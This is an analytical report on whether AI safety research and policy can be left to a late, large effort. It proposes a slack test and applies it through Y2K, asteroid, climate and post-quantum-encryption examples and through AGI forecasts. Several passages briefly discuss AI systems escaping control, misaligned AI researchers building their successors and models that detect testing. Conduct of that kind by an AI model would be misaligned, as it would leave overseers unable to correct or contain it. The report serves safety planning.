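# Problems with built-in deadlines and problems that late, concentrated effort can solve: how to tell them apart, and which kind AI safety is

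## The two kinds of problem and a test that separates them

Work on some problems has to begin long before anyone needs the result, while work on others can wait until the need is close and then be shared among many people. A building has to be started early because the crew cannot put up the fifth floor until the fourth can carry it. A ten-storey block therefore takes months however many builders the owner hires. A wheat harvest can start later because twenty people can bring in a field much sooner than two. A farmer who has waited until the last dry week of August can still save most of the crop by calling in the neighbours.

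People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about which kind of problem theirs resembles. Some think the important research and the necessary laws have to be built in stages, and that anyone who waits for obvious danger will start too late. Others expect most of the work to go better near the time, when more people will want to help, the tools will have improved and AI systems may do much of the research themselves. Both views depend on claims about how long the steps take, how much notice there will be and how quickly help arrives. A test is useful because we can estimate each of these separately.

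### Deadlines, warning and slack

A problem has a *built-in deadline* if work on it stops helping, or helps much less, after a time set by the problem itself. Rain, for example, ends the harvest, and the farmer can't delay the rain. A manager's target date doesn't count, because the manager can move it. *Late concentrated effort* means doing most of the work in a short period near the deadline, with far more people or money than before. It succeeds only if much of the work is *parallelizable*, meaning that people or copies of an AI system can do different parts at the same time.

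Three lengths of time matter. *Warning time*, or W, runs from the moment when people recognise the need widely enough to move resources until the deadline. The first expert to raise an alarm does not start this clock. It starts when enough ministers, executives or funders accept the point that money and staff begin to shift. *Mobilisation lag*, or M, runs from that same moment until the new people, money or rules are at work, so it takes in hiring, training, procurement and the passage of bills. *Serial depth*, or S, is the time that the longest chain of steps takes when each must follow the one before, however many people help; Toby Ord used the phrase, with a skyscraper as his example, in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. What remains is the *slack*:

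slack = W − M − S

If the slack is negative, somebody has to do part of the work before the warning comes.

The last two ideas are familiar from construction scheduling. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, looks for both when it judges whether a schedule is credible. GAO's *Ten Best Practices* define the "critical path" as the longest path through the sequence of activities, and "total float", or slack, as the time an activity can slip before it delays the finish. Mosaic Projects, a project-management consultancy, treats negative float as a sign that the schedule cannot meet its current completion dates, and says it arises when someone has squeezed or constrained the schedule artificially. In an ordinary project, the solution is often to move the date. When the deadline is built in, the people doing the work, at least, cannot move it, so they have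 to start sooner, shorten the chain of activities or mobilise faster.

### What AI safety covers

AI safety includes several kinds of work that share little besides their aim. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, calls an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (scams, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions, and systemic risks such as damage to the labour market. Malfunctions range from unreliability to loss of control, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

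Much of the technical research concerns *alignment*, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. *Control* means monitoring an existing system and stepping in when it misbehaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the technical field into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control, and societal resilience (preparing society for the failures and misuse that the other work doesn't prevent). It excludes policy research, but any account of timing has to include it, because treaties and experiments take time for quite different reasons. From here on, "AI safety" therefore covers alignment and related technical research, security (keeping attackers from stealing AI models or tampering with them), law,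 and international agreement.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. An *AI agent* makes plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, though some sources set a different bar. Casper and Mindermann, for example, require only "most" cognitive work. The difference matters because forecasters often use the arrival of AGI as a stand-in for the deadline, and a lower bar makes that date earlier. *Superintelligence* is AI far beyond human level at any cognitive work. *Crunch time* is Ajeya Cotra's name for the possibly short period in which AI speeds up AI research but is not yet beyond human control. The post *Slowing AI* uses the phrase more loosely, for the time shortly before developers deploy critical models.

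These kinds of work face different constraints. Casper and Mindermann judge the science on AI-generated sexual abuse material comparatively mature, and name the constraints as standardisation, adoption and the need for safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Another hundred researchers would do little to speed adoption. By contrast, researchers still need to invent ways to evaluate models that can recognise when they are being tested. Other work depends on careers and institutions that take time to develop. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* notes that backing candidates for state or junior national office is more valuable if advanced AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because the candidates need time to reach higher office, and that a robust AI safety community in China will probably take a long time to build. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are better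 suited to short timelines. Because a single answer about whether "AI safety" can wait would hide these differences, it makes more sense to ask the question of each piece of work separately.

### The test

The test has two parts. It combines older ideas from project scheduling, parallel computing and cryptography, but the combination is this report's own and is not an established result.

The first part concerns duration. A problem can wait until the warning only if the warning leaves room for both the mobilisation and the longest chain of steps:

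W ≥ M + S

This is the same as asking that the slack not be negative.

The second part concerns volume. Even a job with a short chain may contain more work than people can get through in the time, so a problem can wait only if

(most labour usable at once) × (W − M) ≥ total work

Labour is in people and work is in person-months, though any matching pair of units will do. The term W − M appears because the extra people do nothing until they arrive. The number of people with the right training, the supply of laboratories or computers, and the number of pieces the job can be divided into can all cap the usable labour. On software projects, so can Brooks's law, that adding people to a late project makes it later.

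Computer scientists use the same two limits to analyse programs that run on many processors. A program takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent operations or its total operations split evenly among the processors, whichever takes longer.

The duration part also resembles a rule in cryptography. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that quantum computers will break the public-key encryption now in use, and that organisations have to replace it before anyone builds a large one, and sooner still where secrets must last. Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, gave the rule: if X + Y > Z, then worry. X is the number of years the data must stay secure, Y the years the migration takes, and Z the years until the existing encryption collapses. Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret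 for ten years, needs five years to migrate, and faces a quantum computer in twelve. An eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic and read it in year twelve, so any records sent after year two would be exposed before their ten years are up. The hospital therefore has two years to finish a five-year migration, which is a slack of minus three. Mosca's rule counts from today, whereas W counts from a warning that may not have come yet, and the rule has no term for volume.

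### A worked example

Suppose a problem comes with 24 months of warning, mobilisation takes 9 months, and the longest chain of steps takes 12. The slack is 24 − 9 − 12 = 3 months, so the problem passes the test on duration, and no one needed to work on it before the warning.

If the warning is halved to 12 months and the other numbers stay the same, the slack becomes 12 − 9 − 12 = −9 months. The new people arrive with 3 months left and a 12-month chain of steps to complete, so nine months of that work must already be done when they arrive. A larger budget helps only if it shortens the steps or brings the people in faster.

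The volume part can fail even when the duration part does not. In the earlier example with 24 months of warning and 3 months of slack, 15 months remain after mobilisation. If the field can absorb at most 200 people, they can supply 200 × 15 = 3,000 person-months of work. If the job needs 4,500, they will be 1,500 short, even though no single step is slow.

The remedies are different too. A handful of people may be enough to make up nine missing months in a chain of steps, provided that they know which steps come first and can take them before the danger is obvious. That isn't always possible, because some research needs a system that no one has built. Making up a shortfall of 1,500 person-months in advance would take 25 people five years. It may be cheaper to spend the quiet years training supervisors and building laboratories, so that the field can absorb 300 people when the time comes.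 Those 300 people would supply exactly 4,500 person-months in 15 months, so the job would pass the test.

The job only barely passes, though, and it could still miss the deadline, because the test checks each limit separately and a real job has to respect both together. If most of the divisible work cannot start until the 12-month chain is finished, the 300 people wait a year and then need about 15 more months, for a total of about 27 when they have 15. By a standard theorem on parallel computing, a job takes no longer than the total work divided by the labour, plus S, as long as nobody stands idle while a task is ready. So a job of this size could take anything from 15 to about 27 months, depending on which tasks have to wait for others. A problem that fails either part of the test certainly cannot wait. One that passes both with room to spare probably can, and one that passes narrowly needs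 a closer look.

The inputs are also guesses. If mobilisation takes 13 months instead of the expected 9, the 3 months of slack become a 1-month shortfall. GAO wants planners to simulate a schedule's risks statistically and work out how much reserve time they need for a given level of confidence. It also warns that an unreasonably high float, or slack, can mean that the schedule's logic is missing or invalid. That warning seems to apply well to a young field, where nobody has a full list of the steps and a large slack may only mean that some were left out.

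### Why the two kinds overlap

A problem can have a built-in deadline and still be solvable by a late rush, because the first depends on the calendar and the second on how the work is structured. The harvest has a hard deadline, but neighbours called in late can help finish it because the work divides easily among them. A firm deadline is therefore a reason to calculate whether late effort would be enough, but not by itself a reason to start early.

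A problem with no deadline can also need an early start. A navy that may one day want oak for its ships has no date to work to, but an oak takes about a century to grow, and hiring more foresters won't speed it up. EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a short overview of when to work on which catastrophe, describes the risk from asteroids as spread roughly evenly over time, so no year stands out as the one to prepare for. Once astronomers find an asteroid on course for the Earth, however, there is a deadline. If designing, building and flying a spacecraft to deflect it would take longer than the time left after the discovery, the early steps have to come before the discovery.

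An early start is therefore necessary only when slack is negative or there is a shortfall of labour. The deadline affects the calculation only through W, and a problem with a distant or unknown deadline can do worse on the test than one due next spring.

### What can wait and what should

The test shows only whether a problem can wait, not whether waiting is best.

The main reason to start before it is necessary is that rushed work costs more and fails more often. According to Mosca's slides, hurrying the move to new encryption will be expensive and disruptive and will "lead to vulnerable implementations". This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, but the mechanism is easy to see. On paper, 75 people working for five years supply the same 4,500 person-months as 300 people working for 15 months. But the 300 need recruiting, training and supervising all at once, and when they discover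 in month 14 a mistake from month 3, they have only a month to fix it. Flaws in a safeguard matter more than most flaws because people rely on the safeguard and relax other precautions.

However, early work can be misdirected. People see distant problems poorly, which Ord calls nearsightedness, and may spend years on a version of a problem that never arrives. Early laws can be misdirected too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who risk entrenching ineffective measures if they act on AI too soon and risk leaving society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The EA Forum overview also points out that only people alive now can deal with near-term risks, whereas others can take on later ones, so working on a problem that can safely wait takes time away from more urgent ones.

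## Finding what sets the deadline

The slack formula starts with the warning time, which ends at the deadline, so a planner has to know what the deadline is and what sets it. Sometimes it is a calendar date. But the obvious date is the wrong one to plan around when a job gets harder the longer people leave it, or when harm starts years before the event everyone is watching for.

### A date nobody could move

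For decades programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits. The year 2000 would appear as "00", and a program comparing dates could treat it as 1900. The calendar set the deadline, so no government could postpone it, and anyone who wrote such code could have known the date in advance.

But programs could fail well before 2000, because the fault appeared when a program first had to handle a date after 1999. A bank calculating thirty-year mortgages could run into it in 1970. The US Social Security Administration recognised the problem in 1989, but most organisations took it up much later. Peter de Jager, a consultant, brought it to a wide audience of computer managers with an article in *Computerworld* in 1993. GAO put it on its list of high-risk federal problems in February 1997, and a year later President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the repairs, less than two years before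 2000.

The US Department of Commerce estimated in 1999 that the country would spend about $100 billion on year-2000 computer repairs between 1995 and 2001. Gartner, a consultancy, had forecast a worldwide bill of $300 billion to $600 billion. Little went wrong when the date changed. A ground system that processed images from American spy satellites failed for a few days. In Sheffield, a hospital computer got the ages of pregnant women wrong and gave more than 150 of them a false estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

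People have argued ever since over whether the spending was necessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out in a 2005 article that countries and small firms that had done little came through about as well as those that had spent heavily. Defenders reply that these countries and firms relied less on old custom-built software and bought products that manufacturers had already repaired at other customers' expense. Quiggin's comparison is a good argument against checking in advance every minor system that could be fixed after it broke, but a much weaker one against repairing payroll and banking systems, where a failure would have spread quickly. The dispute is hard to settle because a successful repair leaves no failure to count, and anyone who prevents an AI disaster will have the same trouble proving that they did.

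### A job that grows while it waits

An asteroid on course for the Earth also comes with a date, but here the size of the job depends on how early someone starts. A spacecraft that pushes an asteroid forward along its path puts it into a slightly larger orbit, which takes longer to complete. The delay builds up with every lap. After a time t, the asteroid is behind its old schedule by roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by t. To make it miss its old position by one Earth radius, about 6,400 kilometres, the push therefore has to be

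change in speed ≈ 6,400 km ÷ 3t

This comes to about 7 centimetres per second when t is one year, and 0.7 when it is ten. *Deflection and fragmentation of near-Earth asteroids* (1992), by Thomas Ahrens and Alan Harris, also gives a figure of the order of 1 centimetre per second for a push about a decade ahead. The rule is approximate. It assumes a nearly circular orbit and enough time for the delay to build up over several laps, and a real mission would aim for a wider miss because the Earth's gravity pulls the asteroid inwards.

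NASA tried a push of this kind in September 2022, when its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that circles a larger one, and changed its speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second. The same hit on a lone asteroid of that mass would take about 25 years to shift it by one Earth radius. NASA took about five years from approving the preliminary design to the impact. If astronomers gave ten years' notice and the next mission took as long, five years would remain for the push to work, and the job would need about five such hits. With seven years' notice, only two years would remain, and the job would need twelve or thirteen hits.

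This changes the volume part of the test. The earlier example treated the total work as a fixed 4,500 person-months, but deflecting an asteroid takes more work the later it starts. The practical deadline is the day the necessary push exceeds what any available rocket can deliver. That day comes well before the impact, and a better rocket would move it later.

### A limit that fills up

Carbon dioxide has no date of impact. Much of what a power station emits this year will still be warming the planet centuries from now, so what matters is the running total. Climate scientists turn a temperature limit into a budget, B, which is the amount that people can still emit before they pass it. Suppose the world emits E a year and cuts that to zero in a straight line over T years. On a graph the emissions form a triangle with an area of ET/2. Setting the area equal to the budget gives

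T = 2B/E

With a budget of 400 billion tonnes and emissions of 40 billion a year, the world has 20 years to reach zero if it starts cutting now at a steady rate. If it emits 40 billion tonnes a year for another five years first, it uses up half the budget and then has only 10 years to reach zero. Annual emissions then have to fall by 4 billion tonnes each year instead of 2 billion. Each year of delay shortens the time for cuts by two years, and after ten years of delay the budget is gone.

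These numbers are close to the real ones for 2020. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body, put the budget from the start of that year at 400 billion tonnes for a two-in-three chance of holding warming to 1.5°C, and at 500 billion for an even chance. The Global Carbon Project, a research consortium that publishes yearly updates, put the even-chance budget at 170 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, with emissions of about 42 billion a year. The time allowed for the descent had therefore shrunk from 25 years to about 8. Six years of delay account for roughly 12 of the 17 lost years. Most of the rest were lost because scientists had revised their estimate of the budget, so a planner who had trusted the 2020 figure would have been late even with correct arithmetic.

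The limit is also partly a choice. Governments picked 1.5°C, and avoiding a tonne of emissions after the world passes that limit still prevents some warming. The deadline is when one goal goes out of reach, and later work still helps with the next goal.

### Harm that begins before the visible date

An eavesdropper can copy encrypted messages now and read them once a large quantum computer exists. Under Mosca's rule, the migration to quantum-safe encryption will finish too late if X + Y > Z, where X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years the migration takes, and Z is the number of years until the computer exists. The migration therefore has to be finished Z − X years from now. If the computer arrives in 2036 and the secrets have to last ten years, the deadline is 2026.

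*NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) believes adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. President Trump's order of 22 June 2026, reproduced in Embedded Computing Design's *President Trump Announces Executive Order 14412* (2026), gives the same danger as a reason to switch to quantum-resistant encryption. Federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to protect the exchange of secret keys on their most important systems, and until the end of 2031 to replace digital signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*. The previous deadline was 2035, and Google has set itself a deadline of 2029, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

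By Mosca's rule, these dates still depend on luck. An agency that keeps sending ten-year secrets under the old encryption until the end of 2030 is safe only if no adversary has the machine before the end of 2040. Under the old deadline, that date would have been 2045. The extra year for signatures also fits the rule, because a forger can't use the machine until it exists, so X is close to zero for most signatures. Signatures built into hardware are an exception. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that NSA wants buyers to give them priority because they may be impossible to update after purchase. The deadline for a device that will be in service for fifteen years is therefore its purchase date.

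The other terms change too. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Trump sets US agencies a deadline for post-quantum migration*, the estimated number of physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) needed to break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, fell from 20 million in 2021 to under 500,000 in March 2026. Today's machines are still too small, but a lower requirement shortens Z even without any advance in hardware.

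On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new standards to which agencies are migrating. Anthropic says the method does not break either standard in practice. The experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to move quickly. If the new standards someday need replacing too, Y will be longer than anyone has planned for. This is why Otto and the officials he covers strongly emphasize systems whose owners can swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding everything.

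### AI developers make their own deadline

The deadline for AI safety depends on how fast developers improve their own systems. There is no set date like 1 January 2000 for the Y2K bug, and nothing outside the field determines the deadline the way an asteroid's orbit determines when it will hit. Developers could in principle delay it by slowing down, and it can suddenly move closer when their work speeds up.

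People also disagree about which capability marks the deadline. Safety work may stop helping at a different time from when AI first counts as AGI. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. The cloud seems to have an edge when seen from the valley, but hikers who climb into it find that the mist thickens gradually and can't say when they entered. Ord notes that a piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that current frontier AI already counts as AGI. If so, AGI in that sense was not the deadline, because it has arrived and safety work still helps.

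Ord prefers to ask about *transformative AI*, meaning AI that brings civilisational change. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chooses this threshold because plans that mature after it are likely to be badly disrupted. This makes it the right kind of deadline, though an imprecise one, since his examples could happen years apart.

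The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses narrower milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an *automated coder* as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds the *superhuman AI researcher*, the point at which a company would choose its AI researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI. It also defines *top-expert-dominating AI* as AI that matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work.

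Different work has to be ready for different milestones. For alignment, the most important milestone may be the superhuman AI researcher, because a company could use it to build its successors. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to improve AI further would be extremely dangerous. Security has to be ready sooner, before the system is trained. They also expect that if a company trained this system in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model. Improving security afterwards would not undo the theft. A scheme to support displaced office workers could come later, when AI can do most of their jobs.

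### What the forecasters expect

Ord's example of a late forecast comes from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. The table below compares it with forecasts from Ord, the AI Futures Project and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's forecast is given as Ord reported it in March 2026.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
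|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Most likely year 2028; median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
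| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Erdil, as Ord reported in March 2026 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2045 exists because the dates are for different milestones. An AI system could surpass every human at AI research while still lagging behind humans in some other office job. The AI Futures Project also assumes that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates are earlier than they would be if it allowed for governments slowing development.

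But most of the gap reflects a real disagreement rather than different definitions. Lifland and colleagues say their top-expert-dominating AI could automate all white-collar work, which is close to Erdil's full automation of remote work, yet they give it a substantial chance of arriving about 17 years before his median.

The November forecast rests largely on a new estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Simple extrapolations from that speed-up put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between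 mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched the new estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

That is a serious reason to expect earlier dates, but it is less solid than the number of methods suggests. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Several of the methods rely on data about a single company, including its employees' own reports of how much AI helps them, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warn that their modelling may contain errors. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

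Recent forecasting results also give reason to doubt the late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 had also been too slow. Forecasters who underestimated progress on the next benchmark could still be right about 2045, because the last few occupations could take a long time to automate. But their record makes a late median a poor basis for assuming that there is plenty of time.

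Forecasts also change a lot between one plan and the next. In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project. In August the project reported that its forecasts had barely changed and that events were running at about 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. By November its forecasters thought that AI was already speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the scenario. A ministry that started a three-year programme in January would have seen the date it was working towards move by more than a year within the programme's first year.

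### Two ways to misread an uncertain date

A project due to finish on a forecast's median date has an even chance of being late, so the median is a poor deadline, though it is often used as one. Kokotajlo's March forecast had a median of 2030, but Ord broke it down by presidential term and found a 28% chance of such AI during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later still. Someone who prepared only for the most likely term would probably be preparing for the wrong one. The forecast's peak is no better as a summary, since Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by the end of 2028.

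A planner should instead ask how much risk of being late is acceptable for the work. Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. On his forecast, there is about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, which an author might reasonably accept. On Kokotajlo's forecast, there is a more than one-in-two chance that AI on a par with top experts comes first. Even one in five is a high risk for a safeguard against losing control of AI. A planner who would accept only a one-in-ten risk would have to use the early end of Ord's interval, about 2029, rather than his median of 2038.

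A forecast that names a single year is also easy to discredit. Lifland recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. Ord adds that Kokotajlo's forecast then lengthened and 2027 became an illustration of an early date, but many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction. In March Ord worried that people would dismiss the whole idea once 2027 had passed without incident. By November the scenario's team was forecasting a superhuman AI researcher for 2027 after all.

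The opposite mistake is to take "nobody knows when" to mean "not for a long time". *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual as a common error. In his essay, Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year but does nothing because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. Waiting for the experts to agree doesn't help either. Ord expects the uncertainty about AI to last until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will be possible.

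When the date of a deadline is unknown, a plan has to work whether it comes early or late. thezvi considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 deadline would leave, and equally bad if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year. Officials already work this way with encryption. They have brought the federal deadline forward by five years without knowing when anyone will build a large quantum computer.

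## Finding how much of the work can be done at the same time

A planner who knows the deadline still has to work out how much a larger team could do before it. In the test, this depends on S, the length of the longest chain of steps, and on the most labour people can usefully supply at once. Engineers and economists have been estimating both since the 1960s, mostly for computers, software and industrial products. Their methods give fairly similar results for modest increases in team size but different results for very large ones. Very large increases matter a good deal for AI safety, because copies of an AI system may one day do the work of millions of researchers.

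### The part that won't divide

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that extra processors can speed up a program only so far, because some of its steps have to run in sequence. The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose that 80% of a ten-year job divides perfectly among any number of workers, while the other 20% has to go in sequence. With N workers, the job takes

time = 2 + 8/N years

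Ten workers finish in 2.8 years and a hundred in just under 2.1, but no team can finish in under two. If p is the share of the work that divides, the general formula is

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/N)

The most any team can achieve is 1/(1 − p), which here is five times the speed of one worker.

Going from ten workers to a hundred saves less than nine months. A planner who wants to finish sooner would do better to shorten the two years of sequential work, perhaps by buying a faster machine for the experiment everyone is waiting for.

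In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies the formula to science, where AI can speed up some parts of the work much more than others. If AI makes 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole job goes only about 65% faster. Even if AI did that 40% instantly, the gain would be only 67%. Duraisamy admits that the calculation is simplistic, because the shares can change. For example, a laboratory may run six tests one after another only because it owns one machine, and with five more it could run them all at the same time.

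More workers can also do a bigger job in the same time. Gustafson's law (1988), which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents as the counterpoint to Amdahl's, assumes that people with more processors take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A hundred safety testers can't finish a six-month trial in a week, but they can look for many more kinds of failure during the six months. This helps if the testing would otherwise cover too few kinds of failure, but not if the results are needed before the trial ends.

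### Why adding people can delay a project

Amdahl's formula leaves out the possibility that extra workers slow the work down. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, proposed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law. Newcomers have to learn the work from the people already doing it, and somebody has to divide the tasks again. More people also have to keep in touch with each other. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five people make 10 pairs and fifty make 1,225.

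Suppose five programmers are behind schedule and their manager adds three more. In the first month the newcomers produce nothing, and each takes up half of an experienced programmer's time, so the team does 3.5 person-months of work instead of 5. After that, all eight are productive but lose a tenth of their time to extra communication, which leaves 7.2 person-months of work a month. The result depends on how much work remained when the newcomers arrived:

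| Work left | Five people | Eight people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 person-months | 4 months | 3.3 months |
| 10 person-months | 2 months | 1.9 months |
| 5 person-months | 1 month | 1.2 months |

The reinforcements help when four months remain but do harm when only one month remains. Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick reached a similar conclusion in the 1980s using computer simulations of software projects. Adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always delay it further.

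A manager can reduce the number of pairs by splitting up the team. Ten teams of five, each with one member who keeps in touch with the other teams, have 145 pairs to maintain instead of 1,225. But this works only if the job breaks into ten parts that rarely affect one another, and such parts are much easier to find before the rush than during it.

### How many more people it takes to go faster

Economists usually leave out these details and describe a research effort with one number, λ (lambda). In the simplest version,

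speed of progress = constant × N^λ

where N is the number of researchers. The formula comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a version with a further term, governed by a number β (beta), for ideas becoming harder or easier to find as a field advances. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe λ as the returns to scale of research done at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they lose some of the gain by duplicating and coordinating work.

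To finish k times sooner, a field needs k^(1/λ) times as many people. They work for only 1/k of the time, so total labour rises by a factor of k^(1/λ − 1). For ten years' work in two, k is 5:

| λ | People needed | Total labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times as many | Unchanged |
| 0.75 | About 8.5 times | About 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 25 times | 5 times |

This changes the volume part of the test, which treated a person-month as worth the same in a large team as in a small one. In the earlier example, 75 people could do 4,500 person-months of work in five years, and 300 could do it in the 15 months left after mobilisation. But 300 people are enough only if λ is 1. The late team needs about 476 people if λ is 0.75, and 1,200 if it is 0.5. In either case, a field that had spent the quiet years preparing to absorb 300 people would still miss the deadline.

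### Measurements of hurried work

Studies of industrial projects give a rough idea of λ, because they compare how long a project takes with what it costs. If cutting the time by 1% raises the cost by e%, and most of the cost is labour, then for small changes

λ = 1 ÷ (1 + e)

The economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues studied 29 innovations in the chemical, machinery and electronics industries for a book published in 1971. They asked firms how the cost of each project would have changed if it had taken more or less time, and fitted curves on which cost rises more steeply as the duration approaches a minimum. In 1989 Samuel Graves reviewed this and later work and put the usual penalty at 1–2% more cost for each 1% less time, which implies a λ between about 0.3 and 0.5. At the lower end, doing ten years' work in two would take more than a hundred times as many people. That extrapolation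 is unreliable, since the evidence mostly concerns modest changes to ordinary schedules, and Mansfield's data were managers' estimates of projects they had not run.

Software projects show similar numbers and a stricter limit. Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) used data from 63 projects to predict how long a program of a given size should take. Boehm concluded that a team can cut this normal schedule by about a quarter and hardly ever by more. A later version of his model, which his group calibrated on 161 projects, adds 43% to the labour for a 25% cut. Finishing a quarter sooner therefore takes about 1.9 times as many people (1.43 ÷ 0.75), which corresponds to a λ of about 0.45. Going from ten years to two is a cut of 80%, far beyond Boehm's limit.

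Faster projects aren't always more expensive. Kim Clark and Takahiro Fujimoto, who studied 29 car-development projects in the 1980s, found that Japanese firms took about 46 months and 1.7 million engineering hours to develop a new car, while American and European firms took about 60 months and 3 million hours. The Japanese firms overlapped stages that their rivals ran in sequence, and passed information between them earlier. Mansfield asked what the same firm would pay to hurry, whereas Clark and Fujimoto compared firms with different methods, so their findings are compatible. The comparison suggests that better organisation can shorten a project in ways that adding staff can't.

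For AI research, the estimates are much higher and harder to believe. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages the central estimates for three subfields and gets a λ of 1.40. Taken literally, this means a team could do ten years' work in two with about 3.2 times as many people, using over a third less labour in total. The underlying data measure labour crudely, by counting authors on published papers. Computing power also grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger machines. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who produced the original estimates, called for better evidence in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, including tests in which researchers receive computing budgets at random.

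Many published figures that look like estimates of λ measure something else. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) estimates "returns to research effort", which is λ divided by β, at 0.825 for computer chess, and gives 90% intervals of 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision and 0.25 to 3.10 for linear programming. The chess figure fits a λ of 1 with a β of about 1.2 and a λ of 0.5 with a β of about 0.6 equally well. Doing ten years' work in two would take 5 times as many people if λ is 1, and 25 times as many if it is 0.5. The ratio helps predict whether progress can continue as ideas run out, but not how well a late rush would work.

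A planner without data on the field might reasonably test the plan with values of λ from 0.3 to 0.75. A plan that works only at λ = 1 depends on a large team wasting no effort.

### A ceiling on useful labour

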